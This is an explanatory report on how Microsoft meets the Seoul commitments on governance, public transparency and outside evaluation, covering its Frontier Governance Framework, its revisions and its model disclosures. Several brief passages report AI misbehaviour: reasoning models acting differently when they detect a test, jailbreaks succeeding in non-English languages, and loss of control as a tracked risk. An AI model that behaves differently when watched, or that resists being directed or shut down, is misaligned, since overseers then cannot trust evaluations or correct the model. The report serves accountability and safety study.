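# Microsoft's Seoul commitments on governance, public transparency and external evaluators

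## What Microsoft promised in Seoul and how outside reviewers graded it

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or Seoul commitments, are eight voluntary promises about how companies should handle severe risks from their most capable AI models. The governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea announced them on 21 May 2024 at the AI Seoul Summit, the second in a series of international meetings that began at Bletchley Park, England, in 2023. Sixteen companies signed first. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy of the official text, lists Microsoft and eight other American companies: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI. The other seven were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Samsung Electronics and Naver from South Korea, Zhipu.ai from China, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the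 United Arab Emirates. Four more (Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai) joined on 7 February 2025, as the regulatory news service MLex (2025) reported.

The Seoul commitments set one firm deadline, which was for each company to publish a safety framework by the next summit. The framework had to set out the company's rules for finding, judging and reducing severe risks from its frontier models. The summit opened in Paris on 10 February 2025, and Microsoft published version 1 of its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) that month. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), a November 2025 paper, found that eight of the twenty signatories still had no published framework.

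In Commitments I to V, companies promise to assess the risks of their frontier models before release and at other stages, to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, and to explain how they will keep risks below those thresholds. They also promise not to develop or deploy a model if no safeguard can keep its risks below the thresholds, and to keep investing in better methods for this work.

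The remaining three commitments cover responsibility inside the company, openness to the public and the role of outsiders. They are short, and their wording matters a good deal.

### What commitments VI, VII and VIII require

Commitment VI is first a promise to adhere to the other five. Companies are to do this by "developing and continuously reviewing internal accountability and governance frameworks" and giving people the roles, responsibilities and resources to do the work. A company with an excellent organisation chart would still break VI if it skipped a risk assessment, because the chart exists to make sure the assessment happens. Outsiders can see the chart far more easily than the assessment, so they may be tempted to judge the assessment by the chart.

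Commitment VI gives Microsoft wide freedom in how it organises itself. It sets no interval for the reviews and no measure of "sufficient" resources. It does not require a board committee, a chief risk officer, or a separation between the staff who build a model and those who clear it for release. Microsoft's framework has a governance chapter that covers the decision to deploy and the channels for oversight and reporting. An arrangement of that general kind satisfies the letter of VI, provided that it works and the company keeps reviewing it.

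Under commitment VII, companies must "provide public transparency on the implementation" of I to VI. This reads more naturally as a requirement to keep reporting on how a safety framework is used than as one met by publishing the framework alone. A framework sets out what a company intends to do, while implementation is what the company then does with a particular model, including which tests it runs, what they find, who approves the release and on what grounds. A framework written in February 2025 cannot include test results for a model finished a year later, and VII has no end date. The preamble to the commitments does roughly treat the framework itself as the way to demonstrate compliance, so a company could argue that publishing it is enough.

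Under the preamble, signatories may change their approach as the science develops, but when they do, they must tell the public and give their reasons. This applies to Microsoft, which replaced its 2025 framework with a new version in February 2026.

Commitment VII also has two exceptions. A company may withhold information if publishing it "would increase risk", and it may withhold sensitive commercial information if disclosure would do harm out of proportion to the benefit to society. The risk exception has an obvious use, since a full account of how testers got a model to help with a dangerous pathogen would help someone else do the same. The commercial exception is harder to police, because the company itself weighs the harm against the benefit, and the exception could cover the size of a training run, the plans for an unreleased product or an embarrassing test result. The company also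 has no duty to say that it has withheld anything, so a reader who finds no test results for a model cannot tell whether the company invoked an exception, forgot to publish them or never ran the tests.

The wording is also ambiguous, because the phrase about proportion may apply to both exceptions or only to the commercial one. If it applies only to the commercial one, even a slight increase in risk justifies withholding information. If it applies to both, the company has to weigh the risk of publishing against the benefit, which is a stricter test and probably the more sensible one.

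When a company cannot publish information, it "should still share" it in more detail with trusted actors, including its home government, "as appropriate". Microsoft's home government is that of the United States, where the company has its headquarters. This sharing would partly offset the exceptions, since somebody outside the company would see the evidence. But the public would learn of it only if Microsoft or the government chose to mention it.

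Commitment VIII requires a company to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in checking its work. These could be academics, members of the public, civil society groups or governments. Because of the words "if at all", Microsoft could keep this commitment by stating that no outsider had any part in its risk assessments. It would break the commitment by saying nothing, or by describing outside involvement so vaguely that nobody could tell what the outsiders did.

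The explanation has to cover three different objects, and a company can easily answer for one while appearing to answer for all:

- The risks of the models and systems. A government laboratory that probes a new model for help with cyberattacks before release is taking part in this.
- The adequacy of the safety framework. Here an outsider looks at the rules and asks whether they are good enough, for example whether the threshold for biological weapons sits in the right place. No model need be involved.
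- Adherence to the framework. This is closest to an audit: someone from outside checks the records to see whether the company ran the assessments that its own rules call for and acted on the results.

Outside testing of a model belongs to the first of these and gives no information about the other two. A laboratory could test every model Microsoft releases without learning whether the company followed its own procedure in deciding to release them.

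Other parts of the text call more strongly for outside involvement than VIII does. Under commitment I, risk assessments should consider the results of external evaluations "as appropriate", including those by independent evaluators and home governments. Commitment II calls for thresholds to be set with input from trusted actors. In the preamble, the signatories affirm current best practices, including external red-teaming, in which outsiders attack a model to find its weaknesses. A company that told the public it used no outside testers would therefore satisfy VIII but would still need to explain how it was meeting these other provisions.

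The commitments cover only frontier AI, defined as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that match or exceed the most advanced ones. Microsoft develops its own models, but it also sells other companies' models, chiefly OpenAI's, and builds products on them. A Microsoft model that lags well behind the leaders might fall outside the definition. A Microsoft product built on a leading OpenAI model might fall within it, because the commitments cover systems as well as models, but the text leaves unclear whose system such a product is.

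### The Seoul Tracker

The commitments carry no penalties and appoint nobody to monitor compliance. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a common weakness of voluntary measures, because without monitoring, a public pledge can give the illusion of action while a company changes nothing. The Midas Project (2025), a small watchdog nonprofit, took on part of the monitoring for the Seoul commitments. It announced its Seoul Commitment Tracker on 19 February 2025, nine days after the deadline, with letter grades for the first signatories.

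The results were poor. Ten of the sixteen companies, including Meta, xAI and Mistral AI, had publicly left at least one component of the pledge unfulfilled. Six companies got an F, and the best grade, a B-, went to Anthropic. The published policies received some praise for their content, and many dealt with risks that safety experts had warned about, such as help with biological weapons and cyberattacks. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, lists six of the same sixteen companies as having fully met the commitments, four as having partly met them and six as having fallen short.

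The announcement gives Microsoft no letter grade and no marks on separate components, and neither it nor the ITU summary places the company in one of the three groups. No company scored above a B-, so Microsoft scored a B- at most. The only finding that names Microsoft is that risk thresholds were vague and incomplete at every company, "including OpenAI and Microsoft".

That finding concerns commitment II. It also bears indirectly on commitment VI, which is a promise to adhere to commitments I to V. The Seoul text requires that it be possible to assess whether a threshold has been breached, so a company whose thresholds are too vague to allow this has not fully adhered. The finding has no bearing on whether Microsoft reports openly on its tests or explains what outsiders do.

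It is unclear whether the tracker graded governance or transparency at all. The Midas Project describes it as an assessment of "red line" policies, which set limits that a model must not cross, across five key components. Neither that description nor the February announcement lists the components. The group of commitments on risk also has five items, so the tracker may have stopped before commitment VI, though a matching number is weak evidence. The announcement's findings about policies all concern risks and thresholds. Whatever letter grade Microsoft received, it would be a mistake to read it as a grade for governance or transparency.

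Tyler Johnston, the executive director of The Midas Project, asked readers not to take the grades too seriously. He called the tracker one opinionated view of the policies as written and, where there was evidence, as carried out. He planned to update it as companies published or changed their policies. The February 2025 findings apply to the first version of Microsoft's framework and may not hold for the second.

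### Other reviews

SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, produced a more systematic assessment. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve frameworks that companies had published since Seoul, including Microsoft's, against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For every score, they recorded the supporting quotation, their reasoning and a suggestion for improvement. The study first appeared in December 2025. In the revised edition of March 2026, total scores range from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

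The criteria fall into four groups, of which risk governance comes closest to commitments VI to VIII. It covers decision-making, internal advice and challenge, audit, board oversight, risk culture and transparency. The median company scored 20% on it. The study also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best practice of any competitor on each criterion. For governance, that score was 75%, which is 55 percentage points above the median and by far the largest gap of the four groups. For risk analysis, it was only 28%. Low governance scores are hard to blame on immature science because, as Stelling and colleagues suggest, companies can borrow governance practices from older industries, whereas some methods for measuring AI risks have yet to be worked out.

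Microsoft, like every company in the study except Anthropic, documented nothing like a dedicated executive risk officer. It also scored below 25%, as every company did, on defining its risk tolerance, the greatest probability and severity of harm it is willing to accept. The study found that thresholds often use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition, which agrees with what The Midas Project had found a year earlier by a much rougher method.

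Other results cover the companies as a group and may not apply to Microsoft. Seven of the twelve scored zero for involving internal auditors. Most used phrases such as "may consider" about the most serious decisions, including halting development, and left it unclear who had the final say or a veto. Some had weakened their commitments in later versions without recording the changes or the reasons for them. Microsoft's first version does end with a change log, where it can record such changes.

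These percentages are an imperfect measure of compliance with the Seoul commitments. The study's criteria are stricter than anything Microsoft signed. Commitment VI, for example, does not require an executive risk officer, so a company could fully comply with it and still score badly. The study also measures whether a framework contains a commitment, not how good the commitment is or whether the company carries it out. A company with good practices but a vague framework would therefore score too low, and one with a strong framework but poor practices would score too high. The study acknowledges that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Its more damaging conclusion is that the current frameworks leave so much to the company's discretion that they are better suited to improving its own risk management than to helping outsiders hold it accountable, which is the stated purpose of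 commitments VI to VIII.

The frameworks now carry some legal weight. California's SB-53 requires large frontier developers to publish them and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own. Stelling and colleagues point out that it remains unclear what would count as a violation. Vague commitments make violations harder to establish, both for courts and for outside reviewers.

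Microsoft did better in the August 2025 study by Wang and colleagues, which covers an earlier pledge, the commitments companies made to the White House in 2023. Based on evidence public by the end of 2024, Microsoft scored 73% against an average of 53%. It got zero on the indicator for reporting safety evaluations, meaning that Wang and colleagues found no public document sufficient to show that it had reported them. That indicator is close to the subject of commitment VII, but the evidence cut-off came before Microsoft published its framework and before the Seoul deadline.

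The best-known report card in the field, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), does not cover Microsoft. In the July edition, a panel of seven experts grades nine companies on 37 indicators, including one on the Seoul commitments and four on governance and accountability. The companies are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral.

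## Who inside Microsoft is responsible for frontier safety

Under Microsoft's framework, a few unnamed senior executives decide whether to release a frontier model. A larger structure of councils, reviewers and auditors, much of it older than the Seoul summit, oversees all of the company's AI. Most of what Microsoft can show under commitment VI comes from this larger structure, while the rules specific to frontier models take up a few pages.

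### From first screening to release

Under the 2026 version, Microsoft begins with the leading indicator assessment. Staff test the model on difficult benchmarks of six general abilities, including scientific reasoning, planning and software engineering. Microsoft treats these abilities as precursors of the tracked capabilities, though they are not dangerous in themselves. A benchmark typically qualifies only if the best existing models score below 70% on it, which leaves room for a stronger model to stand out. Staff run the assessment during pre-training (the long first phase, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data), after pre-training, after post-training (the later phase that shapes its behaviour) and before deployment, and repeat it at least every six months.

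A model that shows "frontier capabilities" goes on to the deeper capability assessment, where testers try to get as much out of it as they can. They may fine-tune it, connect it to tools or run it as a team of agents, using the resources a real attacker could be expected to have. They also consider how much the model adds to what people can already do with existing tools. The model then gets a risk level for each tracked capability. For advanced autonomy, a model rates medium if it can do software tasks that would take a person a few hours but needs human help to recover from complex errors. It rates high if it can do several days' worth of general work and recover from such errors itself.

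If a model is rated low or medium risk, Microsoft may release it under its ordinary rules for responsible AI. A model rated high or critical needs further review and stronger safeguards, after which staff must find that the risk has fallen to low or medium. If Microsoft cannot reduce the risk to that level, it promises to pause development and deployment until it can.

The results then go to the "Executive Officers responsible for Microsoft's AI governance program (or their delegates)", with a recommendation that has to make a three-part case:

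- Safeguards have brought the model's risk down to low or medium.
- The model's marginal benefits outweigh the risk that remains.
- The safeguards and documentation allow a secure and trustworthy release.

The officers or their delegates make the final decision. They must also judge whether the staff who made the recommendation tried in good faith to find out what the model could do. This check is sensible because a weak test can make a dangerous model look safe.

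The framework does assign responsibility, and more clearly than most companies, where Stelling and colleagues found that outsiders could not tell who had the final say. The phrase in brackets weakens this, because the framework sets no minimum rank for delegates and does not require them to be independent of the team that built the model. It also does not say who writes the recommendation. For the second part of the case, executives must weigh benefits against risks when their company stands to gain from the release, and no other office holds a veto.

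### Who checks the decision

Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* describes a wider structure in which the Responsible AI Council sits below chief executive Satya Nadella. Brad Smith, the company's president, and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, lead the council, which meets quarterly. The corporate vice presidents on the council are accountable for how their divisions follow the rules, and division leads and "champions" handle the daily work. A central Office of Responsible AI develops policy, defines roles and runs the review of high-risk uses. Smith and Scott would fit the framework's description of the Executive Officers, but Microsoft does not identify them as such.

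Natasha Crampton, the Chief Responsible AI Officer, reviews any change to the framework before Microsoft adopts it. The framework states no role for her in deciding whether to release a particular model, although she could be a delegate.

The framework is subject to Microsoft's normal procedures for internal audit and board oversight, but it covers both in a single sentence that does not specify how often auditors must examine frontier models or who sees their findings. The board committee responsible is the Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee, which receives regular reports on responsible AI and gives guidance. Its remit is wide, and the Transparency Reports do not show how much time it spends on frontier risk.

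Employees can report concerns about the framework anonymously, with protection from retaliation. The 2025 version allowed this, and the 2026 version encourages it. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) adds that the company updated its whistleblower policy over the past year, partly to address concerns about AI. It does not give the number of reports about AI or their outcomes.

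Microsoft's published figures on resources mostly measure workload. Its AI Red Team, a central testing group independent of product teams, carried out 67 operations in 2024 and more than 100 in 2025. Product teams submitted more than 1,300 generative AI cases for expert review in 2024 and nearly 2,500 in the year to June 2026. The governance chapters of the two reports give no headcount or budget for this work. The near doubling of cases could mean that Microsoft hired more reviewers or that each case now gets less attention. Microsoft also simplified the process and now routes cases automatically based on a few factual questions, which may explain part of the increase. Most of these cases probably concern ordinary products, so even a staffing figure would not show whether the people assessing frontier models have enough time and computing power.

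### What changed in February 2026

Microsoft revised the framework a year after first publishing it. The changes that matter most for accountability pull in different directions.

| Provision | 2025 version | 2026 version | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of the framework | Every six months | At least every twelve months | Looser |
| Repeat of the deeper assessment | At least every six months | Only after material changes to a deployed model's risk profile | Looser |
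| Models screened | Those built for or expected to have frontier capabilities, or pre-trained with over 10^26 operations | Those covered by frontier rules in laws such as the EU's, California's and New York's | Mixed |
| Fine-tuned models | No specific rule | Screened if fine-tuning used over a third of the base model's computing power | Tighter |
| Tracked capabilities | Three | Five, of which two have no risk levels | Partly tighter |
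| Publication of revisions | At the time of adoption, "where appropriate" | Within 30 days, if material | Tighter |

The longer review interval is the hardest change to reconcile with commitment VI, which calls for "continuously reviewing" these arrangements. In both versions, Microsoft promises only to hold an explicit discussion of possible improvements, which is not a heavy burden twice a year. Under the 2025 version, Microsoft was due to hold one by about August 2025. It may have done so, but the change log has no entry between February 2025 and February 2026.

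There is a better case for repeating the deeper assessment less often, since it is demanding and a second round may find nothing new if the model hasn't changed. But a model can become more dangerous while its weights stay the same, because outsiders find better ways to prompt it or build better tools around it. The six-monthly screening is a partial backstop, intended partly to pick up gains from new tools. However, it relies on general benchmarks, so it could miss a new method that helps only with, say, a cyberattack. Microsoft also decides for itself what counts as a material change.

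The new rule on which models to screen is probably wider in one respect. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk once its training takes more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of Microsoft's old threshold. But Microsoft dropped a useful provision in the 2025 version that covered any model the company expected to have frontier capabilities, regardless of its size or the law. The scope of this voluntary commitment now depends on legislation, so it will shrink if legislators narrow their rules.

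The list has two welcome additions: loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and harmful manipulation, where a model distorts human beliefs or behaviour on a large scale. But Microsoft is still researching how to test for them and what level of risk to accept. The case to the Executive Officers has to show that a model's risk is low or medium, and nobody can show that for loss of control without defined risk levels. For now, the officers have to rely on their own judgement or leave these two risks out of the rating.

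Microsoft gives reasons for most of these changes, as the Seoul preamble requires. In its change log, it attributes the revision to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and to the New York and California laws. It says it changed the review interval "to align with regulatory obligations" and the timing of repeat assessments to match "emerging industry standards", which it does not name. These reasons are rather weak. A legal minimum explains why a company does at least that much, but not why it should stop doing more. Microsoft also describes both changes as "adjusting" the schedule, so readers have to compare the two versions to learn that it lengthened the interval between reviews and removed the one for repeat assessments.

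The log doesn't list some edits separately. The 2025 version defined frontier capabilities as a significant jump beyond the existing frontier in one general ability, or performance beyond it in most general abilities. The 2026 version drops this definition, although Microsoft still uses the term to decide which models get the deeper assessment. It also drops a sentence about automated monitoring of a model's written reasoning. Only the log's last item, "other edits and additions for clarity and transparency", could cover these deletions, but removing the definition makes the rule less clear.

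The 2026 Transparency Report says the changes "do not reflect shifts in operational policy", which is hard to reconcile with the table above. Microsoft may still repeat its assessments every six months but no longer promise to, or it may never have kept to that schedule. The statement may also refer only to the additions the report has just described, such as the two new tracked capabilities. Each reading has different implications for commitment VI, and Microsoft has published too little about its assessments for outsiders to tell which is correct.

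### Models from OpenAI and other companies

The stated scope of the 2026 version is "first party frontier model development at Microsoft". That phrase appears only in the appendix's passages on loss of control and harmful manipulation, but the screening rule also largely limits the framework to Microsoft's own models. The framework covers another company's model only if Microsoft fine-tunes it with more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If Microsoft does not know the original figure, it assumes 10^25 operations, which puts the threshold at about 3.3 × 10^24. Ordinary customisation for a product is unlikely to come close to that.

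This leaves a large gap, because many of the strongest models that Microsoft sells or builds into its products come from OpenAI and other companies. Microsoft has its own general-purpose models, such as MAI-Thinking-1. Fortune (2025) also reported that Microsoft's October 2025 deal with OpenAI leaves it free to pursue artificial general intelligence alone or with other partners. The framework may therefore cover more of Microsoft's business in future. But in a joint statement with OpenAI in February 2026, Microsoft (2026) still called the partnership "strong and central".

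Outside models do go through other checks. In 2024 the AI Red Team tested every flagship model that Microsoft added to Azure OpenAI Service. When the company brought GPT-4o's voice abilities into its Copilot assistant that year, a team for sensitive uses organised testing of both the model and the product, and helped design the safeguards. Microsoft can also restrict access to a model. According to TechStory, it limited xAI's Grok 4 to a private preview for selected customers after early findings revealed serious problems, though the report gives few details.

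None of these checks includes what Microsoft promises in the framework, such as a risk level for each tracked capability or a case put to the Executive Officers. Microsoft decides whether to offer the model to its customers and which tools and data to connect it to, though it could reasonably argue that the developer knows its own model best and that OpenAI signed the Seoul commitments too. Since the commitments cover systems as well as models, a framework limited to first-party models probably covers less than Microsoft promised.

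### The Deployment Safety Board

In an October 2023 statement for the UK's AI Safety Summit, Microsoft (2023) wrote that it and OpenAI ran a joint Deployment Safety Board for frontier models. The two companies had agreed on capability thresholds that would trigger a review before a model's first release or its later use in products. Teams from both companies prepared detailed records of the risks they had found, measured and reduced. Microsoft then carried out a separate safety review of each product. It said the board's processes began in 2021 and that it had used them for several frontier models, including GPT-4.

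The board's record with GPT-4 was worse than this suggests. A *New York Times* article by Roose (2024) reported an allegation by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that in 2022 Microsoft had tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 in Bing in India without the board's approval. Kokotajlo had heard this secondhand. Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, denied it and said the Indian tests had not used any OpenAI models. The NZ Herald's copy of the article still includes only this denial.

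Microsoft reversed itself after the article came out. Shaw confirmed that Bing had run "a small flight" (a limited trial) that mixed in results from an early version of what became GPT-4. He also confirmed that the board had not reviewed the trial beforehand, though he said approval came later. This admission is the best evidence on the matter because Microsoft had the most reason to deny it.

Later reporting makes the episode look more serious. In April 2026 the *New Yorker* published an investigation based on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents. According to Madhyamam's summary, *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, the investigation found that OpenAI had advised against the test and Microsoft went ahead anyway. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by Keach Hagey of the *Wall Street Journal*, recounts that Altman, OpenAI's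 chief executive, told the company's directors that the joint board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4 when it had approved only one. He did not tell them about the Indian test.

The test took place about two years before Seoul, so it did not break commitment VI, but it shows that having a review body does not guarantee that models are reviewed before release. Microsoft released a model to real users without the review, and the public found out because a former employee of another company spoke to a newspaper. Shaw said the company learned the truth "after more research", which suggests that it had no readily available record of the trial, or that nobody checked the record before issuing the denial.

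It is unclear whether the board still exists. Neither version of the framework mentions it, but the framework covers first-party models, so the board would have little place there. Its absence from the governance and release chapters of the two Transparency Reports matters more, because those chapters cover products built on OpenAI's models. The 2025 report describes the GPT-4o voice review at some length without mentioning a joint board. The board has probably lapsed or lost its importance, although Microsoft may just have stopped writing about it. Either way, Microsoft's public account of who approves the use of OpenAI's frontier models is less detailed now than it was in 2023.

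### What outsiders cannot see

The most important missing fact is who the delegates are. The framework allows them to be staff in the Office of Responsible AI, who would have some distance from the people selling the model, or vice presidents of product divisions, who may be approving models that their own targets depend on.

Internal audit could provide the strongest evidence on commitment VI, because an auditor can check whether staff ran each assessment on time and whether the officers saw the results before release. The governance chapters of the Transparency Reports contain no audit findings on the framework and no information on whether it has been audited. Without budget or staffing figures, nobody outside Microsoft can judge whether the resources are "sufficient".

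Microsoft reports how many generative AI cases go to its experts, but not how many of them the experts stop or delay. It also does not say whether the Executive Officers have ever turned down a frontier model, or how many such recommendations they have received.

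## What Microsoft publishes about carrying out its promises

Commitment VII requires Microsoft to be open about how it carries out commitments I to VI. It could do this by describing its procedures or by showing that staff followed them, for instance by publishing a dated assessment of a named model and the resulting decision. Microsoft describes its procedures at length, but it has published very little to show that staff followed them for frontier risks.

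### The public record since Seoul

Microsoft has issued five main documents on the subject:

- February 2025: the first version of the Frontier Governance Framework
- April 2025: a report to the OECD under the Hiroshima process
- June 2025: the 2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report
- February 2026: the revised framework
- September 2026: the 2026 Responsible AI Transparency Report

The two frameworks are sets of rules, so they cannot show whether anyone followed them. The Hiroshima report is part of a process that the G7 countries began in 2023. Companies answer a common questionnaire about how they find and manage AI risks, and the OECD, an intergovernmental body, publishes the answers. The questions cover a company's general practices, not results for particular models. Microsoft also filed its answers only two months after publishing its framework, when it had little experience using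 the framework.

The 2025 Transparency Report came out four months after the framework, but its main figures, on red-team operations and expert reviews, cover 2024, before Microsoft had a framework. The report's long account of GPT-4o's voice features shows staff carrying out a review, but GPT-4o is an OpenAI model, and the framework mostly covers Microsoft's own models.

The 2026 report was the first that could have covered a full year of the framework in use. Its chapters on trends and on how Microsoft develops and releases AI contain about a paragraph on the framework and a few passing mentions of it. Microsoft uses the paragraph to explain the February revision, including the two new tracked capabilities and fuller descriptions of red-teaming and risk modelling. The paragraph has no figures, and Microsoft does not say how many models went through the leading indicator assessment, how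 many needed the deeper one, or what risk levels they received.

The figures in these chapters describe the wider programme. Besides the generative AI cases that went to experts, staff handled more than 450 reviews of "sensitive uses", such as systems that affect access to healthcare. Nearly 30% of those reviews concerned products built for particular customers. Microsoft's security response centre received over 11,000 submissions in 2025, and more than 600 became full AI safety or security cases. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, which relate to a capability Microsoft tracks, were among the most frequent subjects, but Microsoft does not say how many submissions concerned them or how serious those submissions were. Much of the rest of these chapters is about product safety, staff training and tools that help customers control AI agents.

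Microsoft sometimes reports on implementation in detail, including what staff checked and what they found. For its image generator MAI-Image-2, staff reviewed more than 2,000 images, found a very small number that might be harmful and judged the model's risk to be low. For the previous version, they tightened a child-safety filter even though it then blocked some harmless pictures. The company also disclosed a flaw that let attackers use Copilot to open files without leaving the usual audit record. It searched over 90 million security logs and found no evidence of harm to customers.

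The same report covers MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft's main reasoning model, in a single paragraph. Microsoft lists harmful content, agentic risks and cyber misuse among the key risks and describes a phased release, but gives no test results.

### Testing the promise on MAI-Thinking-1

In the framework, Microsoft makes a more specific promise to publish information about a model's capabilities and limitations, the relevant evaluations and the model's risk level, while taking care with dangerous or commercially sensitive information. It sets no deadline for publication.

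MAI-Thinking-1 is a fair test of this promise because it is probably the most capable general-purpose language model Microsoft has built itself, and it has both a technical report and a model card. It was still the listed reasoning model on 17 November 2026, when Microsoft AI, the company's model-building division, published *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026). The new language models in that announcement include specialised ones for coding and cybersecurity.

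Microsoft clearly keeps the promise on capabilities. Microsoft AI's technical report *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) gives scores of 97.0% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and 52.8% on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks. In comparisons with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, human raters preferred the model's answers 49% of the time and Sonnet's 45%. Against the stronger Claude Opus 4.6, they preferred the model's answers 43% of the time and Opus's 52%.

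The technical report also discloses limitations. Testers obtained harmful content in Yoruba, Burmese and other languages that the model reliably refused to give in English, and further training only partly closed the gap. The most adaptive jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards) succeeded 26.8% of the time, roughly as often as against the two Claude models. Microsoft AI's own red team worked mainly in English and did not test the model's use of tools as an agent.

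Microsoft AI's *MAI-thinking-1 model card*, which dates from the private preview before the wider release in August 2026, is much less detailed. It has no section on limitations and refers readers to the technical report for evaluations. Although Microsoft is the provider, six fields, including supported languages and the acceptable use policy, contain only the words "The provider has not supplied this information."

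Microsoft AI's disclosure on evaluations is mixed. In 15 rounds of internal red-teaming, testers ran more than 2,170 attack scenarios, each 5 to 10 turns long. Successful attacks in the highest-priority categories fell by about 22% between the first tests and the final candidate, but Microsoft AI does not give the starting rate. It also reports that, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics, the model struck a better overall balance than Sonnet 4.6 between handling harmful requests safely and answering harmless ones.

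These tests mostly measure whether a model behaves well under pressure. The framework's risk levels depend on how much the model could help someone build a weapon or attack a computer network. A model may refuse nearly every such request and still have dangerous knowledge that a determined attacker could extract. Tests of that knowledge, which the technical report calls "dangerous-capability / uplift evaluations", were "out of scope for this release". That phrase appears in a passage on red-teaming by Microsoft's central AI Red Team and outside vendors, so it may apply only to their work. But the chapters on evaluation and red-teaming describe no such tests by anyone else.

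Microsoft gives no risk level for MAI-Thinking-1 in the model card, those chapters of the technical report, or the 2026 Transparency Report's paragraph on the model.

This may not break the promise, because the framework may not cover the model. By a standard rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter per token. MAI-Thinking-1 has about 35 billion active parameters, and Microsoft trained it on 33.55 trillion tokens before reinforcement learning, which gives about 7 × 10^24 operations. The EU presumes systemic risk above 10^25, and California's threshold is 10^26. Reinforcement learning would have had to add more than 40% to reach even the EU figure. The framework's 2026 version therefore probably did not require even the leading indicator assessment. Microsoft AI also says the model "does not lead the field", so it may not count as frontier AI under the Seoul commitments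 either.

Readers cannot tell whether the rules did not apply to the model or Microsoft failed to follow them. Microsoft could clarify this in one sentence, by stating that the model was out of scope or that staff had screened it and found no frontier capabilities.

### Other model cards

The safety passages in the cards for Microsoft's smaller models also give no risk level for a tracked capability. Microsoft AI's *MAI Code 1 Flash Model Card* names three sets of cybersecurity and secure-coding tests but gives neither scores nor a risk level. Microsoft AI's *MAI Cyber 1 Flash Model Card* mentions guardrails that monitor and control the model's use inside Microsoft's security system. Its section on known limitations covers weaker performance outside English and inaccurate output, but not misuse. The "low" rating for MAI-Image-2 comes closest to a published risk level, but it concerns harmful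 pictures, which are not a tracked capability.

A risk level would matter most for the cyber models. In its November announcement, Microsoft AI writes that MAI Cyber 2 Flash beats OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the cybersecurity benchmark CyberGymE2E at less than 2% of the cost per task. Defenders and attackers need many of the same skills to find weaknesses in software, and offensive cyberoperations are a tracked capability. The announcement's entry for the model gives its performance and price but no risk level. A small specialised model could match the best general models at this work and still fall below the legal compute thresholds, which now largely determine what Microsoft screens.

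### What readers can confirm

| Commitment | Public documents confirm | Public documents leave open |
|---|---|---|
| I. Assess risks | The procedure, and general safety tests of MAI-Thinking-1 | Whether any named model went through the framework's assessments |
| II. Set thresholds | Written risk levels for three tracked capabilities | Which test results lead to which level, and any levels for the other two |
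| III. Reduce risks | A list of safeguards, and fewer successful attacks on MAI-Thinking-1 | Whether safeguards ever brought a high-risk model down to medium |
| IV. Stop if risks stay too high | A written promise to pause | Whether Microsoft has ever had to pause |
| V. Invest in better methods | Research papers and open-source testing tools | How much Microsoft spends on frontier risks |
| VI. Assign responsibility | The main committees and the revised framework | Who the delegates are, and whether auditors have examined the framework |

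Commitment V is the easiest to confirm because its results are public. In 2026 Microsoft released ASSERT, an open-source tool that turns a written description of how an AI system should behave into tests. Microsoft researchers also found that reasoning models changed their behaviour when they detected a test, and were more likely to comply with harmful requests that seemed hypothetical. This matters for commitment I because a company that relies on staged tests could misjudge what its models will do in real use.

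For commitments I to IV, the evidence consists mostly of rules and of tests done outside the framework. Microsoft may still be following the framework, but have little to publish because it may have trained few or no models that require a full assessment. If no model has needed one yet, it would be useful for Microsoft to say so, since commitment VII asks for transparency on implementation.

### Microsoft's case for withholding

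Commitment VII allows companies to withhold information for two reasons, added risk and commercial sensitivity, and Microsoft gives both. The risk of helping an attacker is a good reason to withhold test questions and details of how the company protects its model weights.

The concern about helping attackers is a poor reason to withhold a model's risk level. An attacker who reads that a model is rated "low" learns only that it would be of little help. A "high" rating might attract some attention, but the framework allows a release only after safeguards have reduced the risk to low or medium. OpenAI published ratings of this kind for GPT-4o in 2024. Microsoft itself suggests that a model's documentation could list tasks that the model consistently fails but would have to perform to be rated high or critical, which would reassure readers without giving them dangerous information.

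Commercial sensitivity is an even weaker explanation, given how much Microsoft AI has already told its competitors. The technical report for MAI-Thinking-1 gives the number of layers, the amount of training data, the type and number of chips and the hours lost to technical faults. It is hard to see why a risk level would be more valuable to a rival than these. A bad rating could reduce Microsoft's sales, but commitment VII weighs commercial harm against the benefit to society, and the public benefits most from disclosure when the rating is bad.

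The details of a refused release might reveal an unannounced product, but a yearly total of refusals would reveal almost nothing. Microsoft could also summarise audit findings without exposing its security arrangements. Neither product secrecy nor security explains the most basic gap, which is that Microsoft does not say whether staff assessed a given model under the framework at all.

### What the law now requires

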